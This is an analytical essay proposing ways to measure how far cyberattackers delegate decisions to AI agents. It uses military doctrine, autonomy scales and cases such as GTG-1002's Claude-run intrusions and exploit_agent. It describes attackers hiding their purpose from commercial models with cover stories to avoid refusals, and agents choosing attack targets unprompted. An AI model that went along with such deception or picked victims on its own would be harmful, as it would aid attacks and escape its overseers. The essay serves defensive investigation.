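Analysts also have to decide whether to credit an execution decision to the operator or the agent. An operator who tells an agent to continue only if a system runs a certain version of a program has made the decision himself, and the agent only checks a fact. If he tells it to continue when the system "looks valuable", he has left most of the decision to the agent. Both instructions contain a condition, so analysts have to assess how much judgement the condition requires.

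An operator may also approve whatever the agent proposes, in which case he appears in the log at every decision point but decides very little. The U.S. Army calls it gambling when a commander risks a force without reasonable information about the outcome. The Australian military warns against treating mission command as "set and forget" and expects commanders to keep checking how the work is going. An approval should count as a decision the operator kept only if he knew enough to refuse and could realistically have done so.

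### What governments keep at the top

*Rules of engagement* are orders that set when, where and against whom troops may use force. The Army treats them as one of several influences on how tightly to control subordinates. A government can use these rules to decide when soldiers may open fire while leaving them free to choose their methods.

Keeping that decision can cause harmful delays. On 12 March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French UN troops near Bihac. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but they could not attack without approval from the UN Secretary-General's special representative, who spent several hours seeking a political solution. After he agreed, bad weather, communication problems and trouble finding the targets again delayed the attack further, and NATO cancelled the mission. Many French soldiers had been injured. The U.S. Air Force uses the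 case to show the harm of holding authority at too high a level, though the representative had reason to worry about the political effects of an air strike.

Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) of 2012 required specific presidential approval for cyber attacks likely to have "significant consequences", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*. It exempted emergency action against an imminent threat or an attack already under way. Less serious operations did not need the president's approval, so the level of approval required depended on how much harm an operation could do.

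Donald Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* explains that the directive had set up an intricate process in which several agencies reviewed each proposed attack. Critics thought the reviews caused needless delay, and supporters thought they made officials consider all the possible repercussions. The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), moved authority downward. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, a White House official says the new process is much quicker and gives more authority to the people who need to make the decisions. Borghard and Lonergan, then at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, noted that US Cyber Command had become a full combatant command in May 2018, only a few months before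 the directive was rescinded.

Press reports in July 2020 described a similar change at the CIA. They said that around 2018 Trump had secretly authorised the agency to conduct its own cyber operations against a handful of countries, including Russia, China and North Korea, without asking the White House each time. The president still chose the adversaries but no longer approved each operation.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. The Air Force considers decentralised execution unsuitable for them because nuclear operations require consistency and uniformity. Yet in the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked and they could not reach him in time. Through this *pre-delegation*, he delegated perhaps the least reversible decision there is because otherwise nobody might have been left to make it, but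 he still fixed the circumstances in which his commanders could act. Attackers face a much milder version of the problem when an agent may lose contact with its operator or have only seconds before defenders shut it out. They may then delegate a serious decision for that situation alone.

### The order of delegation that follows

Attackers who reasoned like these commanders would probably delegate choices of *step* first, then *method*, and *purpose* last. There are many choices of step, such as the exact command to run. They depend on details that only the agent can see in time, and most mistakes do little harm. Choices of method, such as the route through a network, correspond to the "how" that a mission order leaves open. Purpose covers the reason for the attack and what counts as success. It corresponds to the commander's intent, which the Army expects commanders to prepare personally,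 as Slim did, even when a staff writes everything else.

Between method and purpose come *target*, the choice of victim, and *commitment*, the decision to cross a line that is hard to undo. Military practice does not settle which of these should go first. The CIA authorisation let officials approve operations against countries the president had chosen, which delegated commitment but not the broad choice of target. At Bihac, UN forces designated the targets, but a senior official kept the decision to strike. The right order probably depends on which mistake would do more harm. Target decisions can also be divided. The people behind exploit_agent appear to have chosen a kind of victim and let their system find the individual websites.

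This order concerns only which decisions are delegated first. An attacker could keep even the smallest decisions, as Strategic Air Command did over Hanoi. But if an analyst scored the agent's share of each kind of decision separately, steps should score at least as high as methods, and purpose should score lowest. An attack in which a person typed every command while an agent chose the victims would contradict this prediction.

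The top of the scale is hard to apply when orders are vague. The order "Go help Americans" left Webb to work out who needed help and where. An attacker who tells an agent only to "make money" likewise sets a purpose but leaves the agent to decide what kind of crime to commit, against whom, and when it has made enough.

### How well the analogy fits attackers

Militaries don't always follow their own doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the command that writes Army doctrine, concedes that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differs so much from theory. The Air Force admits that its operations have become centralised at every level over the past few decades, even though its doctrine favoured decentralised execution throughout. The predicted order therefore describes how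 a sensible commander would delegate, and attackers, like generals, may not follow it.

Soldiers and commanders build trust slowly, through training and shared experience. Attackers cannot get to know an AI agent that way, but they can test it many times on the same kind of task, and what they learn about one copy largely applies to the next. They may therefore know better how the agent will perform than an officer knows how a new platoon will, at least until the developer changes the model.

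Shared understanding is a bigger difficulty. Commander's intent works because subordinates know the real purpose and can pursue it when the plan fails. Attackers often have to hide their purpose from a commercial model because it might refuse to help, so the agent adapts its actions to a false purpose. An agent told that it is testing a company's security, for example, may stop once it has found a weakness, even though the attacker wants the data behind it. The attacker then has to give it further instructions, each of which is a decision he might otherwise have delegated. The U.S. Marine Corps observes that organisations marked by distrust tend towards detailed control, and an attacker who deceives his own agent has a similar reason to control it closely.

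Agents also face no punishment. A soldier who commits a war crime can go to prison for it, even if a commander is also responsible, and that gives him a reason to refuse an unlawful order. Developers can train a model to refuse, but neither a court nor the attacker can deter it with the threat of punishment. The attacker therefore lacks one of the means armies use to control subordinates when nobody is watching, which could lead a careful attacker to keep more decisions. But many of an agent's mistakes harm only the victims, so a reckless attacker may not care enough to supervise it and could keep fewer.

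A criminal gang is a closer comparison than an army in some ways. Its leader may tell members only what they need to know and has no lawful authority over them. But gang members generally know they are committing a crime, expect a share of the proceeds, and may betray the leader if the police catch them. An agent has no stake in the profits and cannot bargain with a prosecutor, although the company that runs the model may have a record of everything the attacker asked the agent to do.

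An agent that does not know the real purpose is more like a locksmith who opens a house for a thief posing as its owner. The locksmith chooses the tools and technique, so the thief has delegated the method. He has not delegated the decision to burgle the house, because the locksmith does not know about the burglary. Criminal law in many countries treats a person who uses an unwitting helper this way as the one who committed the crime.

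A commercial model that an attacker has misled is more like the deceived contractor, while an unrestricted model, which the attacker can tell the truth, is more like the gang. If the doctrine is a good guide, attackers should delegate more to the unrestricted model, because it can pursue their real purpose when the plan fails. Two cases fit that expectation. The exploit_agent system ran partly on models on the attackers' own machines and broke into websites without anyone's approval, while GTG-1002 relied on a commercial model and kept a person at each major step. But the two groups also differed in their aims and in how much they needed to stay hidden, so honesty with the agent may not explain the difference in delegation.

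## The view that attacks should be graded by level of autonomy

Some security researchers want to give each AI-run attack a single level for how independently the agent worked, similar to the way engineers grade self-driving cars. The standard for cars, SAE J3016, has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, at Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly, and at Level 5 the car would need no steering wheel.

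### The case for levels

Grading by level avoids one of the main faults of work share, because an agent's useless actions raise its share of the work but not its level. An investigator can also grade an attack from a partial record. Anthropic could not see what GTG-1002's hackers did outside Claude, but it saw that they approved each break-in, which is enough to rule out the top level on most scales.

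Defenders who have just found an intruder need a quick way to describe the attack. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, offers one, a "gradient of autonomy". In an *AI-generated* attack, a person uses AI to write a script or a scam email and does the rest himself. In an *AI-augmented* attack, a model works during the attack, for example by writing commands for malware already on the victim's computer. In an *AI-orchestrated* attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. Even these rough labels are useful, because ordinary detection tools may still catch an AI-generated script, while an orchestrated attack leaves defenders much less time to react.

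Levels also make it possible to compare cases. Counting attacks at each level could show whether the more autonomous ones are becoming more common, whereas a single count of "AI attacks" that includes both a scam email written by a chatbot and GTG-1002 is nearly meaningless.

Other industries already grade systems by level of autonomy. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, contains a table of levels of automation. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* whether organisations need a similar scale for AI agents.

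### Where the idea came from

The best-known early scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed ways for people to control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Its ten levels run from a human who does the whole job to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. In between, the computer may suggest options, act once the human approves, or act and report afterwards.

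Later researchers proposed shorter scales. A review of aviation automation by MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the five levels that Endsley and Kiris set out in 1995. At the lowest level, the human decides alone. At the second, the human decides with suggestions from the system. At the third, the system decides but needs the human's agreement. At the fourth, the human can only veto the system's decision, which the US Navy calls command by negation, and at the fifth the human does nothing.

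*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single grade with separate grades for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On this model, GTG-1002 would score high for gathering and analysis, because Claude did nearly all of both. It would score in the middle for choosing to break in, because Claude presented its findings and a human approved, and high for carrying out the break-in.

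Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. GTG-1002's hackers, for example, spent minutes at a time reviewing Claude's findings, which they would not have needed to do if they had done the scanning themselves. The single ladder remained influential anyway, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

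### Two current scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate them with one agent and one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of an article.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** the two divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
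- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

They also propose a test called an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a pass mark, such as 80 percent of the tasks, and first runs the agent without help. An agent that passes is at Level 5. If the agent fails, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject what it proposes. In later rounds the user gives advice, then shares the work, until the agent passes. The user logs each contribution, and the tester works out the level from the log.

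This test measures the least help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to delegation. GTG-1002's hackers may have insisted on approving break-ins that Claude could have managed without them, and the test would not show that. The log is more useful for studying attacks, because an investigator could make a similar record of what the attacker contributed to a real attack.

Mayoral-Vilches adapted the driving scale to security tools by asking which tasks the AI performs by itself:

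| Level | What the AI does by itself | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, and the person uses no tools either | None in practice |
| 1 | Nothing, though tools carry out the person's commands | Metasploit |
| 2 | Plans | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Plans, scans for flaws and exploits them | VulnBot |
| 4 | All of these, and proposes or applies fixes | CAI, his own team's system |
| 5 | The same tasks, in all conditions and without a human | None in 2025 |

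Grading by tasks works for a company testing its own defences, but poorly for attackers, who don't want to fix anything. Judged by its tasks, exploit_agent can't rise above about Level 3, even though it didn't need anyone's approval to break into websites.

Level 5 adds no new tasks to Level 4 but removes the human. Mayoral-Vilches rules out Level 5 if anyone can veto the AI's work, even in a later review. His scale therefore combines the range of tasks with the amount of supervision, and an attacker's agent can be low on one and high on the other.

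Researchers still use the scale. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) places current systems for testing network defences at Levels 3 and 4, because a person has to review the flaws they find before submitting them. In *CAI Fluency*, Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025) sort the same levels into three overlapping bands: AI as a tool (0 to 2), as a partner (2 to 4) and as an agent (4 to 5). The human makes the final decision when working with a partner, but only oversees an agent. Level 4 belongs to both bands, so readers cannot tell from that rating alone whether a human made the final decision.

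### A survey of research agents

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on four levels of autonomy. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, and Level 1 systems assist a human. Level 2 systems do part of the work alone but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Of the 47 offensive systems graded, 39 were at Level 3, five at Level 2 and three at Level 1. Of the 35 defensive systems, only five were at Level 3, with ten at Level 2, fifteen at Level 1 and five at Level 0.

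The difference between 39 of 47 and five of 35 is good evidence of what researchers on each side try to build, but it doesn't establish that attackers delegate far more than defenders do. The systems come from research papers, and Shahriar and colleagues grade the authority each one was designed to have. A researcher who builds a hacking agent usually wants to show that it can finish a task alone, often in a sandbox where mistakes do little harm. A company that lets an agent disconnect its own computers has more to lose. Attackers could also add approvals to a Level 3 system or remove them from a Level 2 one.

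"From start to finish" also covers less of an attack than it seems to. The survey found 50 papers on systems that exploit flaws, but only 13 on what happens after a break-in, three on taking data out and two on keeping access for later. GTG-1002's hackers kept control of moving further into a network and choosing which data to take, and research systems that stop at the break-in never reach those decisions.

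### One attack at several levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. After reviewing many studies, the board found that levels were unhelpful for designing autonomous systems. One reason was that a system can be at several levels at once, because people may control some functions and delegate others. For example, a drone could navigate by itself while a person decides whether to fire. The board wanted designers to assign each function to the human or the computer, and to let those assignments change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

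Attacks can also be hard to place in a single category. Sophos puts a campaign against Mexican government organisations in two of its categories, because the attacker used AI to write scripts and had agents carry out some of the intrusion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives another example.

This 2026 paper sets out rules for governing agents, in which an A2 agent needs approval for every consequential action, an A3 agent acts alone within limits, and an A4 agent can also pass authority to other agents. By Anthropic's account, Claude fits all three descriptions, because it needed approval to break in, chose its own commands, and handed tasks to other copies of itself.

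Supporters of levels can reasonably reply that the board was worried about engineers who design machines around a level, whereas investigators describe attacks that have already happened. Investigators could also agree on a rule, such as grading every attack by the human's role in the decision to break in. This would make the grades consistent but discard much of the information about who made the other decisions. Two attackers who approve every break-in would receive the same level even if one then picked each file to steal and the other left that to the agent.

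### Grading the system or the attack

Most scales describe what a system's designers allow it to do. Feng and colleagues propose certifying the highest level at which an agent can operate, but criminals are unlikely to apply for a certificate, and a user could still delegate less than the certificate allows.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, partly answers this objection by grading the authority an agent exercised during the incident, regardless of what its makers advertised. In one case, a coding agent from the company Replit ran several consequential commands without approval for each. The registry classes that agent as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task its user had delegated. It classes a bot called Remoteli as fully autonomous because the bot kept choosing and publishing text with no human check.

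Attack investigators should adopt this practice, but it does not separate autonomy from delegation. It would probably put OpenAI's agents and exploit_agent together at the top of the scale, as work share would. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes the engineer David Kaber noting a related criticism, that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

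### Where to draw the line

The result of grading can depend heavily on where one level ends and the next begins. The survey's own numbers show how much. Suppose a journalist wants to report what proportion of systems are "autonomous", and has to choose the lowest level that deserves the word:

| Lowest level called autonomous | Offensive systems | Defensive systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
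| Level 3 | 83 percent | 14 percent | 69 points |
| Level 2 | 94 percent | 43 percent | 51 points |
| Level 1 | 100 percent | 86 percent | 14 points |

Offensive systems come out ahead each time, so that finding is sturdy. The size of the difference is not.

Definitions with only two categories are even more sensitive. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies its term only to state-authorised systems that pick targets from a set and act without a human approving "the individual engagement". It excludes three incidents because a human authorised each action against each target. GTG-1002 fits neither description exactly, since its hackers approved each break-in but not each action. It still fails the definition because humans chose the targets. If they had let Claude choose from a list, its classification would depend on whether approving a break-in counts as approving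 an engagement.

The same attack also gets different grades on different scales. By the scales' definitions, GTG-1002 is at Level 4 of 5 on the one from Feng and colleagues, because the hackers acted as approvers. It is at most Level 3 on the scale from Mayoral-Vilches, who holds that required human clicks rule out anything higher, and Level 2 on the scale from Shahriar and colleagues, whose top level is 3. Sophos puts GTG-1002 in its most autonomous category, where exploit_agent would also belong.

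Any scale needs boundaries between its levels, and readers can judge those boundaries if the investigator publishes the definitions with the grade. But there seems to be no common standard. *Separating Capability from Permission* uses five levels because they suit one large company, and says other organisations may want a different number. Until investigators agree on a scale, comparing levels from two reports is about as risky as comparing two work shares.

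### Grading each decision

The useful part of these scales is their description of what the human did, which investigators can apply to one decision at a time. The human may have made the decision alone, chosen from the agent's suggestions, approved its proposal, kept only a chance to object, or left the decision entirely to the agent.

Under this grading, the AI in the GTG-1002 campaign proposed breaking in and a human approved it, while exploit_agent's owners left that decision entirely to the system. The label "AI-orchestrated" hides this difference, which an investigator can report without first deciding which scale is best.

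The investigator should also record whether the human ever refused an approval, since some approvals are automatic. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to make money may be about as risky as an agent that needs none.

The last grade, a decision left entirely to the agent, applies only if a human knew that the decision might arise. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target on their own, but that choice gets no grade for delegation because no human knew it might arise.

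## Which decisions to count and how to weigh them

The three views disagree about what to count and how much weight to give each item, but the measure described below borrows from all of them. An investigator lists the decisions in an operation, sorts them by kind and grades the agent's part in each. The measure is a proposal rather than an established standard, and its weights are based on judgement.

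### Five classes of decision

The decisions in an intrusion fall into five classes:

| Class | The choice | Example from an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why to attack, and what counts as success | Whether to settle for payroll data when the product designs are missing |
| Target | Whom to attack | Which of several manufacturers to break into |
| Commitment | Whether to cross a line that is hard to undo | Whether to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom |
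| Method | Which route to take | Whether to go through the mail server or a supplier's account |
| Step | Which exact command to run | Whether to search a folder by file name or by date |

A choice's class depends on its effect, which may not be obvious from the command. Deleting a file is usually a step, but deleting a company's only backup is a commitment.

Some decisions fit two classes. When Claude created an account that GTG-1002 could use to return later, it chose a method of staying in the network and also took a risk that nobody could undo once defenders noticed the account. An analyst can put such a decision in the highest class it fits, in the order of the table. Otherwise, the analyst could make an agent look more closely supervised than it was by classifying its riskiest decisions as choices of method.

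### Grading the agent's part

Each decision gets one of four grades:

- **0:** the human specified it.
- **1/3:** the agent proposed it and the human chose.
- **2/3:** the agent acted, but the human could have vetoed it.
- **1:** the agent decided alone.

The choice of victim, for example, scores 0 if the attacker types in a company's name and 1/3 if he picks the company from a list the agent drew up. It scores 2/3 if the agent announces its next victim and starts in ten minutes unless he objects, and 1 if he has told the agent to find its own victims and looks at the results a week later.

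The grades between 0 and 1 matter because agents often suggest what humans then choose. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team built a language model with extensive help from AI agents. The team collected 769 task records from 56 participants and noted separately who proposed each option and who selected it. For choices about methods or technical settings, an agent proposed and a human selected in 55.4 percent of cases, while the AI made the final choice in only 9.2 percent. An analyst who had to credit each decision entirely to one side could therefore give the agents anywhere from 9 to about 65 percent of these decisions. If each agent proposal that a human selected counts as a third of a point, the agents' ratio is a little under 0.3. The figures are self-reported, but faulty memories are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

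A decision should get the highest grade, 1, only if the attacker knew the agent would have to make it. This condition is needed because programmers often give up design decisions to agents without realising that the agents are making them, according to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026). An attacker who orders a search of a network may never think about the individual commands, but the choice of commands still gets a 1 if he knows the agent will have to choose some. Unforeseen decisions, such as the OpenAI agents' choice of Hugging Face as a target, get no grade and belong on a separate list.

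The *autonomy ratio* of a class is the mean of its grades. For a class with *n* decisions, graded *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, the ratio is

*a* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

The five ratios, listed side by side, are the operation's *delegation profile*. An investigator who finds no decisions in a class should note that in the profile rather than enter a zero, because a zero means that a human made the decisions in that class.

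### A worked example

Suppose investigators recover the complete log of an operation and find 1,000 decisions in it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Class | Decisions | Grade 0 | Grade 1/3 | Grade 2/3 | Grade 1 | Autonomy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Commitment | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Method | 80 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 48 | 0.80 |
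| Step | 900 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 882 | 0.98 |

The operator set the goal himself. He named four of the victims and picked six from the agent's suggestions. Of the eight steps that would be hard to undo, he ordered two and approved six that the agent had proposed. Each approved proposal counts as one third, so the ratio for commitment is (6 × 1/3) / 8, or 0.25. He left most choices of route to the agent, though he could have stopped 24 of them, and he dictated only 18 commands.

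A journalist will want one number. The simplest is the mean of all 1,000 grades, which is 95 percent. But 900 of the decisions are steps, so steps make up nine-tenths of the result and the operator's choice of goal hardly affects it. The alternative is to give each class a weight *w*, with the five weights adding up to 1:

weighted mean = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

The result depends heavily on the weights:

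| Weighting | Purpose | Target | Commitment | Method | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision counts equally | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 95 percent |
| Speed matters most | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 69 percent |
| Every class counts equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 45 percent |
| Command matters most | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 28 percent |

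The bottom row gives the proposed weights for anyone who needs a single figure for who directed an attack. Purpose gets the most weight because it determines which other choices come up. Target and commitment determine who is harmed and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Method and individual steps get less because an attacker can usually replace a method that fails, and a single step seldom matters. This reasoning supports the order of the weights but not their exact sizes, and no experiment shows that purpose deserves 0.30 rather than 0.40. Defenders who want to know how fast they must react have good reason to prefer the second row.

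Another weakness of the simple mean is that it changes with how finely an analyst divides the work. If the analyst treated each run of ten commands as one decision, the log would contain 90 steps. With the same ratio for steps, the mean of all the grades would fall from 95 to 82 percent, even though the attack and its profile had not changed.

### Why the profile should come before any single number

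Two different attacks can have the same weighted mean. In a second hypothetical operation, the agent picks every victim, while the attacker sets the goal, orders each break-in and types most of the commands. Its ratios, from purpose down to step, are 0, 1.00, 0, 0.10 and 0.33. With the command weights, this operation also scores 28 percent. The first profile fits the order in which military doctrine suggests attackers would delegate, and the second contradicts it, but a reader couldn't tell this from the scores.

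One decision can also change the weighted mean a lot. Suppose that, in the first operation, the operator had decided one of the two questions of purpose and left the other entirely to the agent. The ratio for purpose would rise from 0 to 0.5 and the weighted mean from 28 to 43 percent, while the mean of all the grades would rise only from 95.0 to 95.1. People who think command decisions count most would welcome such a large change, but readers who saw only the 43 percent would not know that it depended on one decision in a thousand.

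The ratios lose information too. A ratio of 0.25 for commitment can mean that the operator approved six of the agent's proposals and specified the other two decisions, as in the table. It can also mean that the operator specified six decisions and the agent took two drastic steps without asking, which is more alarming. Investigators should therefore publish the number of decisions at each grade as well as the ratio. The top three classes contain only 20 decisions in this example, so a report could list them all.

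The grades are spaced a third apart for convenience. Nobody has shown that a veto leaves exactly twice as much to the agent as an approval does. An investigator can test how much the spacing matters by changing it. If both middle grades were worth one half, the weighted mean in the example would be 33 percent. If they were worth 0.1 and 0.9, it would be 21 percent. The five classes keep the same order in both cases, so a claim about which decisions the attacker delegated most is safer than a claim about the overall percentage.

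A profile describes one operation, not the tool used in it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how much autonomy they gave the agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only about 2 percent. Most of the rest was unexplained. If attackers vary as much, an investigator cannot use one group's profile to infer which decisions another group delegates to the same agent.

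### The nearest working precedent

An Anthropic study counted decisions in ordinary work rather than in attacks. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given written instructions, served as the *classifier*, the model that credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions, so Claude's autonomy ratios were about 0.3 for planning and 0.8 for execution. This difference supports using separate ratios, because a single average would have hidden it.

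The two categories don't match the five classes exactly. Planning covers both purpose (what to do and what counts as done) and method (which approach to take). Neither category distinguishes choices that are hard to undo. The classifier also had to credit each decision to either Claude or the user, so it couldn't record that Claude had proposed something and the user had agreed.

The study also gives reason not to treat actions per prompt as a measure of delegation. The average was about ten, but in roughly 2 percent of sessions it was more than 100. People the classifier rated as novices at their task set off about five actions with each prompt, and experts about 12. The classifier recognised experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions, so a long run of actions can follow from a precise instruction as well as a vague one. *Atria Dawn* reports a similar pattern over time.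 Among 22 of its participants, the median rose from 11 actions per prompt to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026. The team cautions against reading this as growing autonomy, because humans still made most of the final decisions and each decision set off more work.

It is less clear how far to trust the classifier. Anthropic compared some of its labels with records that the software keeps automatically. In more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code, the records confirmed that code had changed. This is a good check on the kind of work a session involved, but it doesn't test the labels for who made the decisions. The company also says that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but that could still leave many disagreements, and both models could make the same mistake. Anthropic warns that some sessions may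 be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual transcripts.

The study leaves out the kind of use that most resembles a large attack. Anthropic explains in its notes that it excluded sessions where a user runs a single prompt without a conversation and sessions run through software development kits. Much of that use comes from programs that call Claude automatically. GTG-1002 ran many copies of Claude Code from its own program, so most of its activity would probably have fallen outside the sample.

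An attacker's transcript would also be harder to classify correctly, because his cover story could lead the classifier to record the wrong purpose. It would be sensible to have a model draft the list of decisions and have people check every entry under purpose, target and commitment, because these categories have few entries and mistakes in them matter most.

### Approvals without review

An approval earns a grade of 1/3 only if the operator considered the proposal. For cases where he did not, it is useful to separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, as Aghion and Tirole (1997) do in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a boss hires a subordinate to look for projects, and each of them may or may not learn how good the projects are. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she prefers, whatever the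 subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she accepts his proposal because a choice of her own could easily be worse, so he has real authority even though she still has formal authority.

Let *E* be the probability that the boss informs herself and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. He then has real authority in a share of decisions equal to

(1 − *E*) × *e*

If an agent always has a proposal ready and the attacker looks closely at only a quarter of its proposals, the agent has real authority over the rest, even though the log contains an approval for every one.

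Aghion and Tirole find that bosses are more likely to rubber-stamp decisions when they supervise many people or have to decide quickly. Attackers are in the first situation when they pursue dozens of victims at once, and in the second when they race defenders who are installing a fix. Their approvals may therefore be least meaningful in the fastest and broadest attacks. The theory also gives much attention to how authority motivates a subordinate to make an effort, which is less useful here because an attacker doesn't need to motivate an agent in that way.

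Data on legitimate users suggest that rubber-stamping is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude's requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but a large majority still approved a command they should have stopped.

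People pay more attention to some approvals than to others. The same users who refused only 3 percent of individual requests rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. An approved plan is therefore better evidence of a human decision than an approved command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent did so. An operator who studies every stolen document may likewise pay little attention to the commands that obtained it.

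Investigators should grade an approval 1/3 if there are signs that the human considered it, such as a question, a change to the proposal, an occasional refusal or enough time to read. GTG-1002's operators took two to ten minutes to review findings before a break-in, so their approvals would probably be graded 1/3. If there are signs that the human didn't consider the proposals, such as every approval coming within a second, the grade should be 1. If the operator in the worked example had read only half of the proposals he approved, the ratios for target and commitment would double to 0.40 and 0.50, and the weighted mean would rise from 28 to 39 percent. If the evidence is inconclusive, the investigator can publish one profile for formal authority and another for real authority.

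An operator's silence can also mean two things. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who rubber-stamps decisions from one who knows enough to intervene but chooses not to because the matter is unimportant to her. An operator who watches an agent's announcements and lets most of them pass is like the second boss, so the right grade is 2/3. Decisions that the agent makes and carries out while the operator is asleep get a grade of 1, because he cannot veto them.

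### Decisions built into the harness

Attackers also make decisions before an operation starts, by writing them into the harness. If the harness prevents an agent from touching any organisation outside a list of 20, the attacker has made a decision about targets, and its grade is 0. That decision should count once, when he writes the rule, not each time the harness applies it. Otherwise a harness that checked the list 10,000 times would add 10,000 human decisions to the log, and the agent would appear to have almost no role in choosing targets.

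A permission is different from a rule that settles a choice, because it leaves the choice to the agent. Anthropic found that in June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A person who writes "run anything" delegates the choice of every command, so the choices the agent then makes get a grade of 1.

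Rules between these extremes are harder to score. Decisions that the rule settles are credited to the human, and those it leaves open are credited to the agent. For example, an attacker might allow the agent to use stolen passwords on ordinary computers but not on the servers that control the whole network. Ruling out the servers is one human decision, with a grade of 0. Each choice of which ordinary computer to enter is the agent's.

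Permissions may reveal less about an attacker's intentions than they seem to. Many of the researchers in *Atria Dawn* let their agents run without approvals so that long jobs would not stall, and the team admits that it set the agents' limits more for convenience than to divide authority deliberately. A criminal may switch off approvals for the same reason. The decisions still get a grade of 1, because the grade depends only on what he left to the agent, whatever his reason.

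Reading the harness's code is an easy way to find such rules, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that it doesn't capture how a user and an agent actually interact. The code may contain an approval step, for example, without showing whether the operator answered it carefully, answered it without thinking or disabled it. An investigator should use the code to find out which decisions a human could have made, and then check the log for the ones a human did make.

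### Decisions passed between agents

In a large operation, a lead agent often directs others. It may divide up the work, approve their plans and stop any agents that go wrong. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an agent's user can be another AI, so a lead agent could count as the approver. Counting it that way here would make an attack look supervised when no person was involved, although it makes sense for engineers who design such systems.

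To measure delegation by humans, an analyst should treat all the agents as one and ask what part a human played. If one agent proposes a route and another approves it, the grade is 1. Approval by an automatic check is not a human decision either. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action Claude wants to take and blocks the risky ones, and a human is involved only when Claude asks or after repeated blocks. The classifier's approvals don't count as human decisions even though it may well be a better reviewer than a tired human, since it stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

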